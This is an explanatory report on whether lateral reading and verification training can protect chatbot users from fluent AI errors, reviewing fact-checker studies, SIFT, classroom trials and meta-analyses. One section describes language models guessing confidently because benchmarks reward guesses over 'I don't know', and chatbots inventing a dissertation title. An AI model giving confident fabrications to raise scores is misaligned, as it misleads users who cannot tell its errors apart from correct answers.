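# Can lateral reading and verification training protect users from fluent AI errors?

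## What is lateral reading, and what makes an AI error hard to notice?

Lateral reading is the practice of leaving a page, or an answer, to find out what independent sources say about its author or claims. Professional fact-checkers read this way, and for about a decade teachers and librarians have taught the habit as a defence against unreliable websites. Many people now ask chatbots instead. Chatbots run on large language models, programs that produce text from statistical patterns in a very large body of writing. Their answers can also be wrong, and the errors are hard to notice because the prose is good, there is no author to look up, and the mistake may be in a single date or name. Lateral reading could therefore work on websites but not on these answers.

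### How fact-checkers read

In *Lateral Reading*, Wineburg and McGrew (2017) based the idea on observations of 10 historians with doctorates, 10 professional fact-checkers and 25 first-year students at Stanford University as they judged live websites. The participants could click and search freely, and they thought aloud while the researchers recorded the screen.

One task used two articles about school bullying. One came from the American Academy of Pediatrics, the profession's main body, with 64,000 members. The other came from the American College of Pediatricians, a group of perhaps 200 to 500 members that broke away from the Academy in 2002 over adoption by same-sex couples. The College's site has an official-looking logo, a .org address and articles with abstracts and references. All ten fact-checkers picked the Academy as the more reliable source. Five of the historians could not decide,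 and 60% of the students picked the College.

The groups differed most in how soon they left the College's landing page. The fact-checkers left after 32 seconds on average. One of them stayed for eight seconds, searched for the organisation's name and read about the split on Wikipedia before returning to the article. He understood what its advice against singling out any group of pupils was about only after that reading, and said he would never have known from the article alone. Eight of the ten historians left the page, after 88 seconds on average, as did 16 of the 25 students, after an average of 100 seconds. Seven historians remarked on the references at the foot of the College's article and took them as a sign of legitimacy.

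The gap was just as wide on minimumwage.com, a site that argues against raising wages. Its About page names a nonprofit research institute as its parent. Berman and Company, a public relations firm that lobbies for restaurants and hotels, is behind both. Every fact-checker traced the site to the firm, in just under three and a half minutes on average. Six historians did so in about six minutes, and 40% of the students in about seven.

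Lateral reading requires care as well as speed. When asked to find out who had paid the legal fees in a California lawsuit over teacher tenure, the students were the fastest and the fact-checkers the slowest. The fact-checkers spent their extra time reading through the search results before clicking, which Wineburg and McGrew call click restraint, and confirming the name in a second source. Their answers scored 3.6 out of 4 for quality, against 2.3 for the students.

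The study observed only ten fact-checkers, and the researchers picked the sites. Two of the historians also read much as the fact-checkers did. The bigger limitation is that fact-checkers differ from students in many ways besides their reading habits. For instance, they already know many news outlets and pressure groups, which helps them choose which search result to open. We can't tell from observation alone how much a student would gain from learning the habit without that knowledge.

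### Vertical reading, checklists and SIFT

The opposite habit is vertical reading, which means judging a text by its own features, such as its style, layout, detail or stated credentials. Most people seem to do this by default. In *Lateral reading*, Breakstone, Smith and colleagues (2021) asked 87 US college students, before any teaching, whether a website about global warming was trustworthy. Three left the site to look elsewhere. Among the rest, 23 trusted the .org ending, 21 the presence of links, 14 the look of the site and 14 its About page, all of which a website's owner controls.

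Libraries long taught a version of vertical reading through checklists, some with as many as 30 questions. The widely taught CRAAP test, for example, asks readers to rate a page for currency, relevance, authority, accuracy and purpose. Wineburg and McGrew object that a front group can supply an author, a reference list and clean spelling with little effort, so a checklist could make students easier to fool.

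The digital literacy specialist Mike Caulfield, in *Introducing SIFT, a Four Moves Acronym* (2019), offered a replacement. Where CRAAP is a broad list of things to consider and rate, SIFT is a narrow list of things to do. Caulfield's *SIFT (The Four Moves)* (2019) explains the moves:

- Stop. Before reading or sharing, ask whether the site and its reputation are familiar. Stop again if the search has drifted from its purpose.
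- Investigate the source. Take a minute to learn who is behind the page. A video on the benefits of milk looks different to a viewer who knows that the dairy industry made it.
- Find better coverage. If the claim matters more than the page, ignore the page and look for the best reporting on the claim, or scan several sources to see where experts agree.
- Trace claims, quotes and media to the original context. Find the study, the speech or the full video, and see whether the version in circulation presents it fairly.

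According to the project page *SIFT*, this is one of the two main ways US universities teach information literacy, and a check often takes under 30 seconds. Thirty seconds seems optimistic for hard cases, since professionals needed more than three minutes to find out what was behind minimumwage.com.

Caulfield treats lateral reading as a principle behind at least two of the moves, maybe three, but not all of them apply to chatbot answers. Investigating the source means finding out who is speaking, and a chatbot answer has no author to look up. Finding better coverage and tracing a claim still apply because they start from what the text asserts, but the user has to pick out the claims and check them one at a time.

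### Fluent errors

A fluent error is a false or unsupported statement in an AI answer that is as well written as the correct statements around it. Researchers usually use the word "hallucination", but they don't agree on what it means. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, audited papers from five major conferences and found that only 35% define it as a confident or plausible error. They would reserve the word for confident errors, because an answer that opens with "I am not sure" at least warns the reader. They argue that fluency would be useless as a criterion because nearly everything a current model produces is fluent.

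AI errors are hard to notice because a model produces true and false sentences by the same process and in the same style. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains how the false ones arise by comparing spelling with birthdays. Spelling follows patterns that recur throughout the training text, so models rarely misspell a word. A stranger's birthday follows no pattern. If the date occurs once or never in the training text, the model has little or nothing to go on, but it has thoroughly learned what a sentence about a birthday looks like, and 364 wrong dates fit that sentence as well as the right one. Kalai and colleagues derive a lower bound on errors in such cases. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a model fresh from its first stage of training should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training could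 teach the model to answer "I don't know", but most benchmarks award a point for a right answer and nothing for a blank. A guess can therefore only raise the score, and developers who optimise for these benchmarks end up with models that guess, giving a specific date such as "September 30" rather than "sometime in autumn".

In May 2025 the same researchers asked three chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. ChatGPT answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning" (Carnegie Mellon, 2002), DeepSeek answered "Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning" (Harvard, 2005), and Llama answered "Efficient Algorithms for Learning and Playing Games" (MIT, 2007). All three titles and years are wrong.

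A vertical reader who saw only one of these answers would find nothing on the screen to suggest it was wrong. The spelling is clean, the title suits a computer scientist, the university is famous and the answer gives an exact year. These details make the answer misleadingly believable, though a quick look at a library catalogue would show whether it was right. None of the three chatbots searched the web, and a current one that does would probably get this question right, so the example is better evidence of what fluent errors look like than of how common they are.

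In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested how well people can judge AI answers from the text alone. They showed 122 people answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. They scored these ratings by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one; 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. People scored between 0.59 and 0.60. The models' internal probabilities, which users do not see, scored about 0.75 to 0.78, so they held useful information about which answers were right that the wording did not convey. In a further experiment with 179 people, longer explanations made readers more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

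These are old models, and most of the participants had no expertise in the harder subjects. A specialist would presumably do better, but she would be comparing the answer with her own knowledge, which is already a step outside the text. Other studies are consistent with these results. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), evaluators recognised fewer errors as the answers grew more plausible and fluent. *How do Humans Process AI-generated Hallucination Contents* (2026) measured brain activity in 27 readers in a laboratory and found different responses to false and true words only when the reader recognised the error. A study this small could have missed a weak signal, but the result doesn't support the hope that readers have an unconscious sense of unease that they could learn to pay attention to.

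### Scepticism, verification and reliance

Users can suspect an AI error and still act on it. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, distinguish three things that studies of AI users often treat as one. Scepticism is recognising that an answer may be wrong or may need checking. Verification is checking the answer against at least one other source. Reliance is whether the answer affects what the user decides.

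Doubting an answer, checking it and rejecting it if it is wrong don't always happen together. Suppose a shop's chatbot says customers have 30 days to get a refund, when the real limit is 14. One customer doubts the figure but is too busy to look it up. Another looks it up, finds an outdated copy of the policy that also says 30 days, and becomes more confident in the answer. This still counts as verification, even though the customer missed the error. Someone who dislikes chatbots in general may reject the answer without checking it and be right by luck.

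Accepting the 30 days is overreliance, which means accepting a wrong AI answer. If the chatbot had given the correct 14 days and the customer had refused to believe it, that would have been underreliance, which means rejecting a correct answer. A measure that simply makes people distrust chatbots will reduce overreliance but increase underreliance. Nearly every study that Blanchard and colleagues reviewed measured reliance, but few measured scepticism itself. So when a warning or a lesson changes people's decisions, it is often unclear whether they doubted more, checked more or checked better.

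### How trials measure success

Most trials report an effect size, written d or g, which is the difference between the trained and untrained groups' average scores, measured in standard deviations. If trained students average 12 points on a test, untrained students average 10, and the standard deviation is 4, d is 0.5. If scores follow a bell curve, the average trained student scores higher than about 69% of untrained students.

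Researchers also use this unit for the difference between people's ratings of true and false news. The meta-analysis *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, which covers 194,438 participants, found a difference of 1.12, with true news rated as more accurate. The AUC of 0.59 that Steyvers and colleagues found for chatbot answers converts to a d of roughly 0.3. The materials are too different for a strict comparison, and false stories that fact-checkers have picked out may be easier to doubt than a wrong exam answer. Still, news readers seem to have cues to accuracy that readers of chatbot explanations mostly lack.

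Discernment is the ability to tell true from false, or reliable from unreliable. *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation* explains that researchers commonly calculate it as the difference between ratings of real and false items. Suppose a student takes a test with ten true and ten false headlines. Before a lesson, she believes eight of the true ones and four of the false ones, a difference of four. After the lesson, she believes six true ones and two false ones. If the test had contained only false headlines, the lesson would look like a success, because she now rejects eight of them instead of six. But the difference is still four, so she trusts both kinds of headline less and is no better at telling them apart.

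In *The Misinformation Susceptibility Test (MIST)*, players of *Bad News*, an online game meant to help people recognise misinformation, got better at detecting fake news (d = 0.33), but their general distrust rose by about as much (d = 0.34), and their overall discernment did not improve significantly. *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* (Hoes, Aitken and colleagues, 2024) reports three experiments with 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong, in which common remedies also made people more doubtful of accurate information. The American Psychological Association's consensus statement, *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, leaves open the possibility that some of this is an artefact of study design.

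When most of a chatbot's answers are right, indiscriminate distrust leads users to reject more good answers than bad ones. If 90 answers in 100 are correct, a user who rejects 20 at random will, on average, avoid two errors and lose 18 good answers. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment by Bo, Wan and Anderson in which 400 people solved logic and estimation problems with a language model's advice. The researchers tried a standing disclaimer, highlighting of the words the model was least certain of, and advice that implied the answer without stating it. Each reduced overreliance in at least some conditions, but in general people did not get better at accepting good advice and rejecting bad advice.

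## How much does classroom teaching of lateral reading improve students' judgement?

Lessons in lateral reading get many more students to leave a page and search. They improve students' judgements by less, and in the main trials trained students still earned only about half of the available marks or less. Most of these trials were in the United States, and several come from the Stanford group that first described how fact-checkers read.

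### Six lessons in a school district

In *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet* (2021), Wineburg, Breakstone and colleagues tested the lessons in an urban school district's government classes. After some training, teachers gave six one-hour lessons over three months to 271 high school students, while 228 others took the ordinary course. After piloting a first draft with 441 students on the West Coast, the researchers had decided to teach fewer strategies more thoroughly and spend more time on lateral reading.

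One lesson, whose plan Wineburg and colleagues published as a supplement, covers two mistakes, distrusting a good source and trusting a bad one. The teacher first shows the Against Malaria Foundation's website and judges it from the page alone. Its .com address, plain design, simple language and bright red tabs asking for money might put a student off. The students then search in groups and find that it is a well-respected British charity that the evaluator GiveWell rates as highly cost-effective. Next they look into a tweet from Joseph Mercola, a doctor with more than 280,000 followers, and find warnings from the US Food and Drug Administration about illegal medical claims.

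Sawchuk (2020), in *A ‘Good News’ Story*, reported the early results for Education Week. Students who had the lessons gained about 2.5 points on a 14-point scale, and students who did not gained just over half a point. The benefit of the lessons was therefore about two points, or 14% of the scale.

The taught students' final scores were still low. Andrews (2022), in Stanford's own account of the trial, *It doesn’t take long to learn how to spot misinformation online*, says that they did twice as well as before but earned only half of the possible points. Sawchuk's figures suggest an even lower final score, since a 2.5-point gain that doubles a score brings it to about 5 out of 14. Sawchuk described an earlier analysis with about 460 students, which may explain the difference.

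The trial is good by the standards of this field, but I would not lean on its sample size.

Sawchuk reports that the researchers randomly assigned three of the district's six high schools to the lessons. If they drew lots within pairs of similar schools, the taught school would come out ahead in all three pairs one time in eight even if the lessons had no effect. The statistical analysis accounted for the grouping of students, but the study still had only six schools. There was also preliminary evidence that Black students and students who did not speak English at home improved less than their peers.

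The same group wrote the lessons and the test. Four of the six tasks showed students only a doubtful item: a sponsored article, an anonymous photograph, a climate website with fossil fuel funding, and an unattributed post. The other two asked students to compare a good source with a bad one. Students who had only become more suspicious could therefore have gained some marks without getting better at telling good sources from bad, although tasks that ask for an explanation make this harder.

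### College students with accurate and inaccurate items

In *Improving college students’ fact-checking strategies through lateral reading instruction*, Brodsky, Brooks and colleagues (2021) tested 230 first-year students on a mix of trustworthy and untrustworthy content. The students attended a large public university in the north-eastern United States that admits all applicants. Four instructors each taught a civics course both with and without the new material, so differences between teachers could not easily explain the result. The 136 students in the sections with the new material spent three classes learning Caulfield's moves and three more practising them on claims about immigration, and had three homework assignments. The other 94 students took the usual course.

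Before and after the lessons, each student judged four items. The trustworthy ones included a news story about a school district that gave students rocks to defend themselves with, and an article reporting that most breast cancer patients do not need chemotherapy. The untrustworthy ones included a clinic's page on treating cancer with baking soda and a report of a child's skull at a supposed sex-trafficking site. Students rated their trust in each item and explained why. Graders gave 1 point for reacting to the content itself, 2 for showing an intention to investigate, 3 for a search that led to a wrong verdict and 4 for a search that led to a right one.

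The table gives the share of students who earned the full 4 points after the course.

| Type of item | Taught students | Control students |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph | 28.7% | 1.1% |
| Claim or video from an interest group | 14.2% | 1.2% |
| Science or health article | 24.3% | 0% |
| News story | 43.7% | 1.1% |

On average, the taught students scored 2.22 and the control students 1.15. The improvement was modest in absolute terms: the average taught student earned full marks on only about one item in four, and 39% of taught students did not earn them on any. The difference is still about 1.5 standard deviations, which is very large for a few hours of teaching, because the control students almost never searched and so their scores barely varied.

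The scoring also makes it hard to say how much students' verdicts improved. A control student who distrusted the baking soda cure without looking anything up had the right verdict but could not score above 2, so the 1% figures don't mean that 99% of control students were fooled. Students could also be right by luck, because the graders accepted two or three of the five trust ratings as correct for each item. A student who searched, learned nothing and picked a rating at random would have been right 40% to 60% of the time.

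Students did not report their own habits accurately. Before the course, they said they used lateral reading strategies between "sometimes" and "often", but only 7% reached a correct verdict by searching on at least one item. After the course, taught students who had done this at least once reported no more lateral reading than those who never had. Surveys that ask people whether they check what they read will probably overstate how many do.

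Results also depended on the teacher, even when the slides and script were the same. The odds of full marks on an item were about four times as high with one instructor as with another, though the estimate is rough. Students who attempted more of the homework also did better. Practice may have helped them, or diligent students may have been more willing to search and write down what they found.

Studies of other programmes report similar gains. In *Civic Online Reasoning Across the Curriculum*, McGrew and Breakstone (2022) added the lessons to ninth-grade biology and geography classes and found significant improvement among 574 students. Brodsky, Brooks and colleagues studied a Canadian curriculum called CTRL-F in *Instruction Increases Canadian Students’ Preference for and Use of Lateral Reading Strategies*.

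### Students who search and still get it wrong

The online course that Breakstone and colleagues tested separates searching from judging more clearly. Before the teaching, only three of the 87 students had left the climate website. The students took four one-hour modules as part of a summer nutrition course. They watched videos, evaluated sources about food and then saw a recording of an expert evaluating the same sources. The test was about social and political topics, so the students had to apply the skill to subjects the modules had not covered.

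Average scores rose from 3.95 to 7.08 out of 13. The course had no control group, but its two sections took the two versions of the test in opposite orders, so their scores on each version can be roughly compared. On one version, one section averaged 3.59 before the modules and the other averaged 6.49 after them. On the other version, the averages were 4.30 before and 7.70 after. An easier second test therefore can't explain the gain, but something other than the modules during those five weeks might.

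On the climate task, 67 of the 87 students (77%) now left the site and consulted at least one other source, but only 36 of them (41% of all students) correctly questioned the site's credibility. The other 31 either decided that the site was credible or rejected it for irrelevant reasons. The 77% is probably higher than it would be in daily life, because the instructions reminded students that they could open a new tab.

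*Measuring what matters* gives a better idea of what goes wrong. It covers 109 students whose biology teacher taught five hour-long lessons over the 2021–22 school year. Attempts at lateral reading on a similar climate task rose from 7% to 61%. Some of the students who searched found out who was behind the site but wrongly concluded that they could trust it. Their reasons included that engineers worked for the organisation and that it received money from large companies such as Exxon Mobil, funding that should have made them doubt it.

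Younger students had even more trouble. Kohnen, Mertens and Boehm (2020), in *Can middle schoolers learn to read the web like experts?*, gave an eighth-grade class a 90-minute workshop. They recorded the screens of 16 of the students, who thought aloud as they judged live websites, about six months before the workshop and again two to three weeks after it. The students judged different websites each time, and the study had no control group.

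The students changed how they searched after the workshop. They opened a new tab 26 times, up from 12, and searched for the website's name 19 times, up from 7. But they picked a credible source from the search results seven times both before and after. They looked for a site's funder without prompting twice before and once after, although the workshop had covered funding.

How well they judged depended on the task. When they had to choose between vaccination pages from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, and a group called VacTruth, 13 of the 16 picked the CDC and gave good reasons. When they saw only the site of the Environmental Policy Alliance, a front group, 12 of the 16 misjudged it and three gave a sound explanation.

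Richard Berman, whose public relations firm is also behind minimumwage.com, backs the Alliance. Several students found this out but could not make use of it. One read an entry that described how Berman's firm ran dozens of front groups, but was impressed by a photograph of him on *60 Minutes* and by the familiar restaurant chains among the firm's clients. Others let the search box complete the Alliance's name and ended up reading about the Environmental Protection Agency, a real government body. Another student searched for whether the CDC was credible, got news stories about scandals at the agency, and decided that the CDC and VacTruth were equally unreliable.

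Kohnen and colleagues conclude that students need to know what kinds of organisation exist online before a search can help them much. A 90-minute workshop can teach students the steps of a search, but not the knowledge that professional fact-checkers start with. Sixteen students are too few for precise estimates, but the recordings are consistent with the results for the older students, many of whom learned to search while fewer learned to interpret what they found.

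### The average of 64 studies

*Judging a text by its author* (Fendt, Muth and Edelsbrunner, 2025) combined 64 controlled studies with 17,120 participants in total. Only 14 taught lateral reading, and the rest taught one of three older approaches. Sourcing trains readers to ask who wrote a document, when and why. Multiple document literacy trains them to compare and combine several texts. Historical thinking trains them to weigh a document's author and context and to check it against other documents.

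The 64 studies yielded 246 results because many measured more than one outcome. The effect size here is g, which is d with a slight correction for small samples.

| Results included | Average effect (g) | 95% confidence interval | 95% prediction interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 246 results | 0.42 | 0.35 to 0.49 | −0.33 to 1.17 |
| Lateral reading | 0.55 | 0.35 to 0.75 | −0.34 to 1.44 |
| Historical thinking | 0.42 | 0.31 to 0.52 | 0.01 to 0.82 |
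| Sourcing | 0.41 | 0.30 to 0.51 | −0.30 to 1.11 |
| Multiple document literacy | 0.35 | 0.24 to 0.45 | −0.47 to 1.16 |

With a g of 0.55, the average student who learned lateral reading would score higher than about 71% of untaught students. The confidence interval shows how precisely the studies estimate the average effect, and it lies well above zero. To judge the likely effect of its own lessons, a school can use the prediction interval, which is the range in which the effect of a new study of the same kind is expected to fall. For lateral reading, this range runs from a moderate harm to a very large benefit.

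The lower end of the interval is an unlikely outcome. If the effects follow a bell curve, about one new result in ten would be zero or negative. Still, the average is little help in predicting how much any one course will achieve.

The meta-analysis explains little of why some courses work better than others. Results were somewhat better when students practised on the open internet (0.55) than when the teaching used no digital technology (0.38), and longer lateral reading courses also seemed to do better. Fendt and colleagues add that in two experiments from their own group, the later one from 2025, guidance from trainers who adapted to the learner worked better than fixed materials. But when they put all the significant features into one model, the share of variation that chance could not explain fell only from 87% to 85%.

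The evidence that lateral reading works better than the older approaches is also weak. The difference had a p-value of 0.093, meaning that a difference at least this large would turn up about 9% of the time if the approaches were equally good. Fendt and colleagues call this significant because they use a 10% threshold, but it doesn't meet the 5% threshold most psychologists use. The studies also differed in their students and tests, so even a clear difference might not be due to the approach.

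### Searching improves more than judging

Fendt and colleagues also grouped the results from all four approaches by the outcome measured. Search behaviour, such as whether students search in a structured way, improved by 0.51, knowledge about sources by 0.52, and reasoning about sources by 0.42. Credibility judgement, the ability to tell credible sources from unreliable ones, improved by only 0.29. The difference between search behaviour and judgement was significant even at the usual 5% level (p = 0.044). It is therefore odd that their discussion describes the lessons as having "comparable effectiveness" on all four outcomes.

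The average taught student searched better than about 69% of untaught students, but judged credibility better than only about 61% of them.

Part of the gap arises because judging a source takes several steps. A student has to leave the page, choose a useful result, understand what it shows about the source, and change her mind if necessary. Lessons mostly drill the first step, but students can fail at any of the later ones, as the student who admired Berman's client list did.

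Another reason lessons improve searching more than verdicts is that almost no students search beforehand, while many already guess correctly. Suppose 100 untaught students judge a website without searching, and 50 of them are right by luck. After lessons, 60 of them search, and 30 of those find the decisive fact and understand it. The other 70 still guess, and 35 of them are right. The number who search has risen from 0 to 60, but the number who judge correctly has risen only from 50 to 65.

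A smaller effect on verdicts therefore doesn't show that searching is useless, since every student in the example who searched well got the answer right. But a rise in searching is a poor guide to how many people will avoid an error, and avoiding the error is what matters to someone deciding whether to take a medicine or believe a news story.

Many studies don't separate using the strategy from reaching the right conclusion. Fendt and colleagues criticize some researchers for combining the two in a single score, so that in some designs a student who reaches the right conclusion without searching gets the lowest mark. The scale that Brodsky and colleagues used for the college students has a milder version of this problem. When a test gives marks for the habit that the lessons taught, its effect size partly measures whether students followed instructions. This could inflate the 0.55 for lateral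 reading in particular, since leaving the page is both what students were taught and easy to score.

### Are unsuccessful results missing?

A meta-analysis can only average the results that researchers report, so the average comes out too high if studies that found no effect go unpublished. Fendt and colleagues ran several checks for this publication bias and concluded that it is unlikely, but one of the checks suggests there was some.

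Of the results they collected, 51% were statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce an effect so far from zero. They then used a method called z-curve to estimate what share of all the tests that researchers ran would have been significant. The estimate is based on how far the significant results exceed the threshold for significance. Large studies of strong effects tend to exceed it by a wide margin. If many results only just exceed it, the studies were probably too small to detect their effects reliably, and many similar tests should have produced non-significant results. The estimate was 16%, with an interval from 6% to 32%.

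So the literature contains about three times as many significant results as the method's estimate implies. The collection has about 196 results for every 100 significant ones, but a success rate of 16% would imply about 625 tests. Even at 32%, the top of the interval, there should be more than 300. The interval for the observed rate is 45% to 57%, so the two intervals do not come close to overlapping.

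A gap like this usually suggests that unsuccessful results went unreported. Some researchers may never have published a failed study. Others may have measured five outcomes and reported the two that worked, or tried several analyses and kept the one that reached significance. This can happen without bad faith, and the figures can't show which of these happened.

The other checks, a funnel plot and two related tests, found nothing wrong, but they are designed to detect only one pattern, in which small studies report larger effects than big ones. They can miss other kinds of selection, especially when effects vary as much as they do here. Fendt and colleagues asked researchers for unpublished work, but 59 of the 64 studies were published articles. Fewer than 20% of the researchers they asked for original data replied.

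There are reasons not to take the z-curve result too literally either. The method works best with independent results, but these 246 came from only 64 studies. The wide interval also shows that its estimate of the expected success rate is imprecise. The method estimated that 69% of the significant results would be significant again in an exact repeat, which would be surprising if most of them were flukes. Selective reporting is also unlikely to explain the largest changes in the classroom trials, such as the one in which the number of students who left the climate website rose from 3 to 67 out of 87.

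The lessons probably do improve students' judgement, but by less than the published average suggests. One of the corrections that Fendt and colleagues tried lowers the overall effect from 0.42 to 0.36, and the true figure could be lower still. They did not publish a corrected figure for credibility judgement, but if that effect shrank in the same proportion, it would fall from 0.29 to about 0.25. The average taught student would then judge sources better than about 60% of untaught students, compared with 50% if the lessons made no difference.

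## Do short lessons work for the adult public?

Short lessons seem to improve adults' discernment slightly, but it is unclear whether the improvement lasts even two weeks. Most adults who use chatbots will never take a six-hour course, but they might read a page of tips, spend a few minutes on a lesson inside a survey or, if they are keen, take an hour-long online course. Telling people to check things without showing them how is also risky. In five experiments, people who searched the web to check a false news article became more likely to believe it.

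### A national trial in Germany

*Boosting Media Literacy Using Lateral Reading and Online Search Interventions* reports a randomised trial that compared two lessons in a nationally representative sample of 2,666 German adults. The lateral reading lesson taught people to tell trustworthy news outlets from untrustworthy ones, while the online search lesson taught people to look up a specific claim and judge whether it was credible. The two lessons roughly match two of Caulfield's moves, investigating the source and finding better coverage.

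Both lessons improved discernment slightly, but not all the effects were statistically distinguishable from zero. People in both groups also seemed to search for more information. On average, the lateral reading lesson lowered trust in untrustworthy sources, while the search lesson raised trust in trustworthy ones. The increase in trust is encouraging because many remedies for misinformation also make people doubt accurate news. The trial found no evidence that either lesson backfired.

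Two weeks later, discernment had improved in every group, including the control group, and there was no longer a detectable difference between them. This doesn't necessarily mean that people forgot the lessons. Suppose a lesson raises the taught group's score from 10 to 11 while the control group stays at 10, and two weeks later both groups score 12. The taught group hasn't got worse, but its overall gain can't be attributed to the lesson, because the control group improved just as much without it.

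Several things could have raised everyone's scores. People may have got used to the task, the second set of items may have been easier, or the first survey may have made people think harder about the news they read. The result at two weeks fits two explanations. The taught groups might have kept their skills while the control group caught up, in which case the lesson might still help people who never take a survey about misinformation. Or the taught groups might have lost their skills while practice raised everyone's scores, and the lesson would then have had no lasting benefit.

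A small difference could also have persisted undetected. If a third of the participants were in each group, a simple comparison of two groups would have a margin of error of about 0.09 standard deviations, so an initial effect of 0.10 that had shrunk by half would usually go undetected. Adjusting for participants' earlier scores would reduce the margin of error, and losing participants before the follow-up would increase it.

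Berger, Kerkhof and colleagues (2023) found in *Debunking “Fake News” on Social Media* that a brief media literacy lesson still helped after two weeks, so the German result may not hold for every short lesson.

### Outside sources or cues in the text

The content of a short lesson seems to matter a good deal. *Differential Effects of Digital Media Literacy Interventions* reports a preregistered online experiment in which 1,336 people received one of five lessons or none. Each lesson gave general warnings about misinformation, advised people on correcting other people's posts, or taught skills for checking content. The checking lessons taught people either to look for cues in the content itself, such as odd formatting, or to consult outside sources through lateral reading and reverse image search.

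All five lessons improved people's knowledge of digital literacy, so a quiz on the material would have made them all look successful, but their effects on judgement differed. Lessons on content cues made people more sceptical of both true and false news. Lessons on outside sources raised trust in true news and lowered belief in false news, and people who took them also used the skills more.

This is the clearest evidence from adults that lateral reading works better than vertical reading. Cues such as odd formatting also appear in many accurate posts, so readers who look for them will find reasons to doubt almost anything, but an outside source can give them a reason to believe something.

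A tip can still help when it points people to an informative cue. *Unbundling digital media literacy tips* (2026) tested individual tips on social media posts and found that only those drawing attention to the source improved people's ability to judge accuracy. Tips that encouraged general scepticism did not. The study attributes the source tips' success to its choice of posts, in which the source was a very good guide to accuracy. These tips would presumably help less with posts from unfamiliar accounts or text with no named source.

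### MediaWise for Seniors

The largest gains come from a one-hour online course for older Americans, but participants chose to take it. MediaWise, a non-profit journalism organisation, ran the course during the 2020 US election. It taught lateral reading, reverse image search and similar skills through videos, exercises and quizzes, at a slow pace, with familiar presenters such as the television journalist Christiane Amanpour. *A digital media literacy intervention for older adults improves resilience* (Moore and Hancock, 2022) compared 143 people who completed the course with 238 older adults, recruited through a survey company, who did not take it.

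Each person judged six headlines before the course and six different ones afterwards, half of them true. Course takers' accuracy rose from 64% to 85%, while the control group's rose from 55% to 57%. Most of the course takers' improvement was on true headlines (52% to 88%) rather than false ones (75% to 82%), so the course did not work by making people suspicious of everything.

MediaWise recruited the course takers, who were already nine percentage points more accurate than the control group before the course. People who sign up for an hour-long course on misinformation, finish it and fill in two surveys are probably keener than most to learn and to show what they have learned. The control group helps rule out an easier second set of headlines as the reason for any improvement, but it can't show what the course would do for people who would not have signed up.

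The test also suited people who had just learned to search. According to the review *Effectiveness of Interventions for Addressing Digital Exclusion in Older Adults*, course takers' probability of researching a headline before judging it rose from 4% to 71%. All 12 headlines came from stories that the fact-checking site Snopes had already checked, so anyone who looked one up had a good chance of finding a verdict. Many false claims are never fact-checked. The course shows that motivated older people can learn in an hour to look things up, but the 85% is probably too optimistic for claims that nobody has checked.

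### Better judgement or more suspicion?

*The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion* pools the individual responses of 30,530 participants in 30 experiments. "Prebunking" means preparing people for misinformation before they encounter it. The analysis uses signal detection theory to measure people's ability to tell true from false separately from their general readiness to believe things.

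Let H be the share of true items that a person believes and F the share of false items. The function z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 70% becomes about 0.52. The theory then defines two measures:

- Discrimination: d′ = z(H) − z(F). It rises when someone believes more true items, fewer false ones, or both.
- Criterion: c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]. It rises when someone believes less of everything.

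The table shows the pooled analysis's estimates of how people tested soon after the intervention compared with control groups. The ranges are 95% credible intervals, the Bayesian counterpart of confidence intervals.

| Intervention | Change in discrimination | Change in criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Media literacy training | 0.078 (−0.002 to 0.161) | 0.106 (0.049 to 0.157) |
| Payment for accuracy | 0.199 (0.089 to 0.314) | −0.017 (−0.091 to 0.053) |

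The analysis concludes that media literacy training did not improve discrimination. This is a bit too strong, because the interval only just includes zero and a very small improvement is more likely than none. The evidence that training made people harder to convince is much stronger.

If training changes d′ and c by the estimated amounts, someone who believed 70% of true items and 30% of false ones would then believe about 68% of true items and 25% of false ones. That is an improvement if half of what she reads is false, as in many of these tests. But Moore and Hancock cite an estimate that only about 1% of the news Americans consume is false. At that rate, out of 1,000 stories, she would reject about 24 more true ones and, on average, half a false one more. Everyday news is easier to believe than the items researchers pick for tests, so she would probably reject fewer true stories than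 this, but the additional stories she rejected would still be mostly true.

Even without training, people tend to err on the side of doubt. In *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, participants recognised false stories more reliably than true ones, by 0.32 standard deviations.

Money can't teach anyone a skill in the middle of a survey, so if people judge better when they are paid to be right, they already had the skill but weren't trying hard enough. Given the result for payment, some of what looks like a lack of skill in these experiments is probably a lack of effort, which a lesson may do little about.

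The pooled figure for media literacy covers lessons with different content, so it doesn't estimate the effect of lateral reading. A mix of lessons that teach people to consult outside sources and lessons that encourage general suspicion could easily produce an average like this one. The analysis also excluded people with missing answers, often treated the midpoint of a rating scale as missing, and lost about 28% of its participants.

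Researchers who use the same theory also disagree. The pooled analysis found that psychological inoculation, which uses games or videos to show people weakened examples of manipulation, only made them stricter. *A signal detection theory meta-analysis of psychological inoculation* (2026), which covers 33 experiments with 37,025 people, instead found that inoculation improved discrimination without making people more suspicious. Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Belief in & interventions against misinformation*, presented early work on another pooled analysis and said it was not yet clear whether such interventions help people discriminate or just make them more sceptical.

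### When searching makes people believe false news

Lessons in lateral reading are based on the assumption that looking something up will help. Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues tested this in five experiments in the United States between 2019 and 2021, reported in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (2023). In all five, searching made people more likely to believe false articles.

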